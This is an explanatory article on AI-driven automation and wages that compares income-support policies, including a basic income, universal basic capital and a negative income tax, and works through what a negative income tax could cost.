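Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, doubts that people will run out of automated things to buy. He imagines a Mongolian economist centuries ago predicting that machines would soon provide all the horses, yurts and yogurt anyone could want, so people would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented a vast range of new goods, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. Demand can also revive, as it has for computing. Computing's share of the economy had been falling even as the number of transistors soared, but renting an Nvidia H100 chip cost more in 2026 than three years earlier because better AI models had made computing more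 useful.

Even if Trammell is right about shares of income, total pay need not fall. If automation makes the economy ten times larger, workers' share of income can fall from 60% to 6% without reducing their total pay. Dividing that pay is a harder problem. If a small group owns most of the machines, everyone else's pay depends on what that group chooses to buy, and very rich people invest much of their income instead of spending it. Workers who lose other jobs would also compete for relational work, which could lower wages for that work. Many of the American telephone operators displaced between 1920 and 1940 found new work, but at lower pay.

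Imas doesn't present his argument about the relational sector as a forecast. He says economists lack basic data on what premium people would pay to keep a human involved in different services. Without that data, the argument is a reason to think that mass unemployment isn't inevitable, but not a good reason to expect most people's wages to hold up.

### Comparing policies for AGI

That uncertainty makes it hard to choose policies in advance. In their essay on eleven possible policies, Jacobs and Imas consider welfare and resilience, people's agency and democratic power, how feasible each policy is, and whether it would last across different economic scenarios.

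These criteria can conflict, as Imas's comments on three proposals show. A universal basic income, which pays everyone the same amount, could protect living standards, but people with no other income would depend on whoever controlled the government. Universal basic capital would give everyone shares in companies. Owning property might make people less dependent on politicians, but the shares could take years to pay much, and a portfolio of today's leading AI companies might not include the firm that later dominates. A negative income tax pays people on low incomes an amount that shrinks as they earn more. It would provide an income floor as soon as it took effect, but a later government could abolish it.

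In a companion paper, Jacobs and Imas assess twenty-four interventions in labour, welfare and tax policy. Their scenarios range from mild disruption to a theoretical future in which the economy needs no human labour. They favour a phased, "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. A least-regret policy may not be the best one for any particular future, but it aims to avoid doing much worse than the best policy in any of them. This is a sensible aim because AI forecasts differ so widely.

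Their method of comparing the policies is less persuasive. They use what they call an automated, multi-agent evaluation, which presumably means that several AI agents judge the policies. This makes it practical to ask the same questions about twenty-four policies in many scenarios, and it could reveal weaknesses that a small team would overlook. But no country has experienced AGI, so the agents' judgments cannot be checked against real results. If the agents run on the same model, or on models trained on similar text, their agreement may only reflect what economists have already written.

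A ranking also depends on how much weight each criterion gets. Suppose policy A scores 8 for welfare and 4 for agency, while policy B scores 5 and 8. With equal weights, B scores higher, by 6.5 to 6. If welfare counts for 70%, A leads by 6.8 to 5.9. Choosing the weights is a question of values, which no automated method can settle. The ranking would deserve more trust if it stayed the same with different weights and AI models, and if the same method could predict the results of past policies. One possible test is the negative income tax, which the United States tried in four experiments between 1968 and 1982, finding that recipients worked somewhat less.

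### How a negative income tax works, and what it could cost

Suppose the government guarantees every adult $12,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned:

payment = $12,000 − (0.50 × earnings)

| Earnings | Payment | Total income |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $10,000 | $7,000 | $17,000 |
| $20,000 | $2,000 | $22,000 |
| $24,000 | $0 | $24,000 |

People who earn more always end up with more, but they keep only half of each extra dollar, or less if they also pay other taxes. Unlike wage insurance, the payment doesn't depend on having lost a job, so it would help a graduate who has never found one.

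The cost rises quickly if many people lose their earnings. For example, in a town of 100 adults where 20 earn $10,000 a year and 80 earn $60,000, the payments would cost $140,000 a year. If the higher earners paid 20% of their wages in tax, the government would collect $960,000, and the scheme would use about 15% of that revenue. If AI then eliminated the jobs of 30 higher earners, payments would rise to $500,000 and revenue would fall to $600,000, so the scheme would use 83% of revenue.

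A government could make up the difference by taxing profits, capital or consumption, provided that automation had made the economy richer. If nobody in the United States earned anything, paying $12,000 to each of roughly 270 million adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, around a tenth of the country's current GDP. An economy several times larger could easily afford that if it could tax the owners of the machines. Funding the guarantee would be harder if AI were only slightly cheaper than the people it replaced. An employer that swaps a $60,000 worker for a $58,000 AI system saves $2,000, far less than the $12,000 guarantee. Imas and Trammell think this is possible but unlikely on a large scale, because AI good enough to replace so many workers would probably also make the economy grow quickly.

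The tax in this example would also do little about the falling wages that Imas expects to come first. A bookkeeper whose pay dropped from $60,000 to $30,000 would receive nothing. Raising the guarantee to $40,000 at the same withdrawal rate would give the bookkeeper $25,000, but everyone earning less than $80,000 would then qualify for a payment, leaving far fewer people to pay for it.
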